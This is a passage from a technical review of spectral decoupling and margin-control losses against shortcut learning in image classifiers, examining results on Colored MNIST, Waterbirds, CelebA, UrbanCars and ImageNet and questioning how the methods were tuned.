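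On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark, and networks use it to recognise cartons. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered accuracy by 25.4 points with plain training and 26.0 points with SD. Changing the backgrounds lowered accuracy by 5.2 points with plain training and 5.3 with SD. The researchers count both results as cases where SD strengthened a shortcut, but the differences are too small to treat as an effect without a measure of random variation. Because the earlier layers stayed fixed, SD also could not change which features the network learned.

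### Conditions that go with success or failure

The next table sorts the tests by how well the best method in each study performed on the same measure, which is a rough gauge of how easily such a network can learn the core feature.

| Test | Shortcuts | Plain training | SD | Best result in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, both cues misleading | 2 | 28.4% | 61.2% | 90.8% |
| CelebA, average of groups | 1 | 80.3% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
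| Tissue with blank squares | 1 | 75.2% | 83.7% | 87.5% (control) |
| Biased MNIST, 2022 version | 6 | 36.8% | 37.1% | 69.6% |
| Biased MNIST, 2021 version | 7 | 42.0% | 41.3% | 56.6% |
| BAR | 1 | 51.3% | 51.3% | 55.9% |
| GQA-OOD | many | 44.8% | 46.9% | 47.2% |
| COCO-on-Places | 1 | 35.6% | 35.4% | 43.6% |

The last column separates SD's successes from its failures better than the number of shortcuts does. SD's gains were large where some method exceeded 85%, and about two points at most where none exceeded 70%. The number of shortcuts does not separate them, since SD helped with two shortcuts on UrbanCars but did nothing with one on COCO-on-Places. The pattern in the last column agrees with the equal-margins theory, which requires a reliable core feature. But it was noticed only after the fact, in eight comparisons that also differ in network, number of classes and tuning, and two of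 the three large gains may partly reflect a shifted decision threshold.

A controlled test would vary the core feature and the shortcut separately, which is possible with SpuCoMNIST, a dataset of digits on coloured backgrounds. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as part of the SpuCo benchmark, whose main comparison includes neither SD nor margin control. Shrinking the coloured area from large to small raised the worst-group accuracy of plain training from 0% to 97%. With the large area, making the digits noisier lowered GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 67.2%. If the theory of strong penalties carries over to networks trained on this dataset, SD should reduce the effect of the shortcut's size but remain vulnerable to noise in the digits.

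Joshi and colleagues also found that the core feature in Waterbirds is hard to learn from the training images alone. Networks pretrained on ImageNet reached 88% worst-group accuracy when every batch contained equal numbers from each group, while networks trained from random weights reached only about 51%, close to guessing. Puli and colleagues' reported gains from margin control on Waterbirds probably depend on pretraining too, since a loss function cannot make a network rely on a feature it never learns.

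Access to shortcut labels also matters. In all three tests with large gains, the researchers tuned or selected models using such labels, validation data that weighted the groups equally, or the test set itself. The COVID-19 experiment did not use shortcut labels, and SD failed to reduce the bias. None of these studies shows SD weakening a shortcut when the researchers tuned it without knowing about that shortcut.

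Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

### Missing from recent comparisons

Newer studies rarely fill these gaps. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, notes that researchers seldom compare their methods with similar ones, partly because they use different terminology and assumptions. It also warns that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to exploit an unknown one. *Peel, Don't Whack*, a 2026 paper on edits that change a suspected shortcut, points out that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data.

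Two other papers from 2026 illustrate that SD is no longer a common baseline. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* compares its method with eight others on five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* adapts a vision-language model, which links images with text, and lists 15 baselines. Neither paper's comparison includes SD or any other margin-control loss, although both include JTT and Correct-n-Contrast.

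A limited search found no independent benchmark scores from 2025 or 2026 for SD or margin control on image classifiers, fine-tuned language models or vision-language models. Lim and colleagues tested SD in 2026, but only on small simulated clusters. The newest comparable scores are therefore Li and colleagues' 2023 results on UrbanCars and ImageNet.

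## Whether the trained network still uses the shortcut

Nearly every test of SD measures accuracy, which can rise while a network keeps using the shortcut. One experiment in *Gradient Starvation* tests for the shortcut more directly, by training networks on coloured digits and then removing the digits from the test images so that only the colour remains. The SD-trained network's predictions still followed the colour, even though it classified coloured digits about as well as a network that ignored colour.

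### Coloured digits with noisy labels

In Colored MNIST, a network must tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Shape is the core feature, and the shortcut is the digit's colour, red or green. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that recognised every digit would score only 75%. Colour agrees with the noisy label for 90% of images in one training set, 80% in a second, and 10% in the test set. A classifier that used colour alone would score about 85% on the combined training data and 10% on the test data.

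The researchers compared SD with two methods that need to know which training set each image came from. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training set. Colour's link to the label differs between the two sets while shape's stays the same, so this criterion favours discarding colour. Risk extrapolation (REx) relies on the same difference. For SD, the researchers merged the two sets into one. The table gives averages over ten runs.

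| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| SD | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Plain cross-entropy on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

SD raised test accuracy by almost 45 points and matched the methods that had more information. *Gradient Starvation* calls this remarkable, but notes that the researchers tuned every method on the test environment, as is usual for this task, and that the result is only a probe of what SD can do.

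The tuning matters especially for SD because nothing in the merged training data marks colour as the shortcut, and colour predicts the label better than shape does. IRM can distinguish colour from shape by comparing the training sets, but SD uses them merged and can't compare them. The researchers chose the settings using the test environment, where colour usually predicts the wrong label, and this supplied the information missing from the merged data.

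### Removing the digits

The researchers then gave the trained networks four versions of the test images: grey digits, coloured digits, blank grey images, and blank images with only the colour. On the colour-only images, plain training and SD both scored 9.4%, while IRM scored 49.6%, which is close to guessing. Colour matches the label in about a tenth of the test images, so a network that follows the colour nearly every time would score about 9.4%.

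The paper argues that a network trained with SD, without access to several environments, does not learn to ignore colour. Instead, it learns both colour and shape, and its prediction follows shape when the two indicate different classes.

The two-term logit from the bird example, with shape and colour in place of body and background, shows how this can happen:

*f* = *a* × shape + *b* × colour

Each cue is +1 or −1, and shape is 0 on a blank image. The weights below are invented, but the models in the three rows behave like models trained with plain training, SD and IRM.

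| *a* | *b* | Shape and colour disagree | Only colour is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | follows colour | follows colour |
| 3 | 2 | follows shape | follows colour |
| 3 | 0 | follows shape | no preference |

Shape outweighs colour in the second row, but colour has no effect on the decision only in the third. Accuracy on coloured digits is the same in those two rows. Colour-only images can't be used to tell the first row from the second, because accuracy on them depends only on whether *b* is positive, not on its size.

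The networks' confidence on colour-only images gives some idea of how strongly they rely on colour. The paper reports the entropy of their predictions, which was 0.00 for the plain network and 0.41 for SD. If entropy is measured in natural logarithms, 0 means complete certainty and about 0.69 means a 50/50 guess, so 0.41 corresponds to a confidence of about 86%, or a logit of about 1.8. Colour indicates the right label in 85% of training images, so the SD network seems to have learned how reliable colour was in training.

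*Gradient Starvation* interprets the lower confidence as a sign that the network is missing the other features it needs. That may be true, but the network is still 86% confident in its answer for an image with no digit in it.

Because this network's logit follows the colour of a blank image, its last hidden layer must contain that colour. SD therefore passed the accuracy test here but failed the two stricter tests, which require the output not to depend on colour and the features not to contain it.

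### How much colour matters when there is a digit

A blank image is unlike anything in the training set, so the probe may overstate the role of colour in ordinary use. The accuracies above allow a rough estimate for images that do contain a digit. Let *p* be how often the network predicts the class that the digit belongs to when colour points to the same class, and let *q* be how often it does so when colour points to the other one. If label noise is random and the network has not memorised its training images, then

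training accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6*p* − 0.1*q*

test accuracy = 0.25 − 0.15*p* + 0.65*q*.

| Method | *p*, colour agrees with shape | *q*, colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| SD | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| IRM | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Plain cross-entropy on grey digits | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The last row is a check on the method. The images there have no colour, so the two values should be equal, and they almost are. The plain network's training accuracy on coloured digits is above 85%, so it memorised some labels, but its test accuracy alone gives a *q* of about 0.2.

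On this estimate, colour changed the SD network's predicted class on a few per cent of digits, no more than under IRM. The difference between 0.90 and 0.87 is about as large as the variation between runs, so the true effect on the predicted class could be zero.

This is hard to reconcile with a logit in which colour always adds or subtracts 1.8, because shape would then have to contribute more than 1.8 on nearly every image. It seems more likely that the network does not simply add the two contributions, and that colour counts for less when a digit is visible. Recolouring the same digit and comparing the two logits would test this directly, but the paper reports no such test.

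### Why the penalised loss cannot explain the result

SD's accuracy on Colored MNIST is puzzling, because its loss is lowest for a network whose predictions follow colour. In the merged training data, colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of the images, and shape is right and colour wrong in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11%, so colour is right about 65% of the time when the two disagree. The penalty never changes the class that an ideal minimiser predicts, so that minimiser would follow colour in every disagreement, at any penalty strength. It would score 85% in training and 10% on the test.

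The SD network scored 70.0% in training, 15 points less than colour alone would give, so it was far from this minimiser. Equal margins cannot explain its behaviour either, because the 30% of training images it misclassified had negative margins and the rest had positive ones. The theory of Puli and colleagues does not cover this task, because it requires a core feature that determines the label.

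The appendix of *Gradient Starvation* shows that the course of training and the choice of settings both played a part. The researchers trained the network with plain cross-entropy for 450 steps, then switched on the penalty for the rest of the 2,000 steps. They chose 450 through a search that used the test environment. The paper notes that ordinary overfitting begins at the same step, and suggests that researchers might therefore find the right moment without looking at the test data.

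The appendix also lists a penalty strength of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Under the paper's formula, a penalty this weak would let margins grow to about 8.7, so it could not plausibly reduce training accuracy to 70%. The code probably scales the penalty differently from the formula.

### Results that depend on the starting point

Two independent studies repeated the experiment and found that SD fails without a period of plain training first: *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) and *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022). The second study used a network with two hidden layers and tried five penalty strengths. Both teams used test-environment data to choose settings. The table gives SD's test accuracy.

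| Starting point | Zhang and colleagues | *Quantile Risk Minimization* |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 49.8% | 49.4% |
| After plain training | 65.5% | 70.3% |
| After learning a broad set of features | 69.8% | not tested |
| For comparison: trained on shape alone | 72.1% | 72.1% |

The third row refers to Bonsai, a method by Zhang and colleagues that trains a network in rounds. Each round favours features that earlier rounds did not find, and a final step combines the features from all rounds in one network.

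The scores for training from random weights are no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues chose the stopping point with the highest test accuracy, and an untrained network would already score about 50%, so SD seems to have made no progress in their test. Across the nine methods they tested, too much plain training could lower the final accuracy by more than 20 points, which makes it less likely that a rule of thumb about overfitting would reliably find the right moment to switch from plain training.

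In another experiment, they trained a network on images without the colour cue, so that it relied only on shape, and then continued training it on the coloured images with one of six methods, including SD. They used the strongest penalty in their search range. Test accuracy fell from its starting value with all six methods as training shifted the network towards colour.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods such as IRM drift from the right solution because the penalty may be too weak to enforce its constraint, or because the constraint may also allow solutions that use colour. The explanation for SD is simpler. Its loss is lower when the network relies on colour, whatever the strength of the penalty, so a network that starts with the right solution can reduce its loss by moving towards colour.

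SD's 68.4% therefore looks like a temporary result that would change with further training. One possible mechanism is that plain training first uses colour to give most images large margins. Those margins are too large once the penalty begins, and gradient descent may then reduce the weight on colour faster than the weight on shape. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

Lim and colleagues used an easier version of the task, without label noise, so shape determines the label, as the equal-margins theory requires. Colour matched the label in 95% of the training images and half of the test images. A small network still reached only about 92% test accuracy under cross-entropy, squared error and SD alike, compared with more than 98% for a network trained on ordinary MNIST. If it classified 98% of the images with the usual colour correctly, it got only about 86% of the others right.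 They tried SD only at λ = 0.1, where it gave no visible benefit.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Lim and colleagues also tested an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs to see whether its predictions were closer to the true label or to a "shortcut label" that they defined for each dataset. On Waterbirds, the shortcut label is "waterbird" for waterbirds on water and "landbird" for everything else. On CelebA, it is "blond" for blond women and "not blond" for everyone else.

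| Dataset | Match with true label | Match with shortcut label |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 0.82 | about 0.83 |
| CelebA | about 0.951 | about 0.953 |

The figures were the same for cross-entropy, squared error and SD. Lim and colleagues conclude that shortcut features dominated the network's output and that controlling the margin did not prevent this.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the shortcut label was built from a network's own predictions. Each of the four groups in the test set was given the label that a converged network predicted most often for that group. That network's predictions must therefore match the shortcut label at least as well as the true label.

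On Waterbirds, the two labels differ only for waterbirds on land. The shortcut label therefore matches the network's predictions more often than the true label does if the network classifies fewer than half of these birds correctly. The paper reports the share of each group that the network classified as waterbirds, averaged over five runs, but doesn't name the loss.

| Bird | On water | On land |
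|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 92.7% | 47.2% |
| Landbird | 24.0% | 0.6% |

Waterbirds on land make up about 11% of the test images. The network classified 52.8% of them as landbirds and 47.2% as waterbirds, which gives the shortcut label a 0.6-point advantage overall, most of the reported difference. On CelebA, the labels differ only for blond men, who appear in less than 1% of the photographs, and the network classified 40.4% of them as blond.

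These rates show what the network used better than the match scores do. If the logits in each group follow bell curves of equal width, changing the bird moves the average logit by 2.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, and changing the background moves it by 1.5 to 1.8. The background has a large effect, but the bird's is larger, so "dominated" is too strong. A label based on the background alone would match only about 64% of the predictions.

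SD's match scores were no different from those of cross-entropy. If the order of the two scores is reliable at this precision, SD still got fewer than half of the waterbirds on land and fewer than half of the blond men right. That is far below the worst-group accuracy of about 80% that Puli and colleagues reported for SD on both datasets. But Puli and colleagues tuned SD with group labels, whereas Lim and colleagues used a single λ of 0.1. The result from Lim and colleagues shows that untuned SD can leave a network's use of the shortcut unchanged, but not that it does so at every setting.

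They also measured what they call availability, or how well a label aligns with the leading eigenvectors of the NTK and therefore how easily the network can learn it. After 1,000 training steps on Waterbirds, the shortcut label's availability exceeded the true label's by 0.015 under cross-entropy and 0.018 under SD. On CelebA, the gaps were 0.020 and 0.016. The differences between cross-entropy and SD are small compared with the variation between runs, so SD did not clearly reduce the shortcut's advantage in availability.

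### Other tests of what the network uses

Heat maps, which mark the image regions that affect a prediction, have not helped much in showing whether a network still uses the shortcut. On the tissue images with planted squares, Pohjonen and colleagues found no significant difference between the maps for SD and weight decay. If SD had stopped the network from using the squares, the maps should have differed. But heat maps may miss a change in how strongly each region affects the prediction, so the tissue may still have come to count more than the squares.

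The UrbanCars benchmark comes closer to testing invariance. There, SD weakened the effect of the second object but not the effect of the background. However, like the estimate for Colored MNIST, this result is based on predicted classes rather than logits.

No one seems to have published an experiment that changes only the shortcut in a photograph and compares the logits of a network trained with SD or another margin-control loss, or one that trains a probe to read the shortcut from such a network's features. Puli and colleagues' claim that margin control mitigates shortcuts on photographs and comments is therefore based only on accuracy and loss.

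### When a learned shortcut does no harm

*Gradient Starvation* defends SD by arguing that learning a shortcut is acceptable as long as the network also learns the core feature. It borrows a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, and once it has learned the arrows, nothing in training pushes it to learn more. The paper holds that "learning the red arrows is not an issue per se" and that the harm comes from failing to learn chess.

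The argument works well when the network is later used on data without the shortcut. If new games have no arrows, the arrow term in the logit is zero, so the size of its weight does not matter. The grey digits in the Colored MNIST probe correspond to this case.

If the arrows are still there but point to bad moves, the network must also give chess more weight than arrows. The coloured test digits correspond to this case, and the SD network mostly passed. But colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so the training data did not favour this weighting. Reaching it required a well-chosen starting point and tuning on the test environment. When the core feature determines the label, the data do favour this weighting, and the defence is stronger.

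Even then, the core feature must be clear in every image the network classifies. Once the digit was gone, the network's predictions depended entirely on colour. The shortcut must also stay within the range seen in training, because a stronger shortcut could outweigh a core feature that previously determined the prediction.

The defence also applies only to the predicted class. Many systems use the score, for example to rank patients by risk, and a shortcut that shifts scores slightly can change the ranking without changing any predicted class. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the aim was to reduce errors or to keep the shortcut out of the decision.
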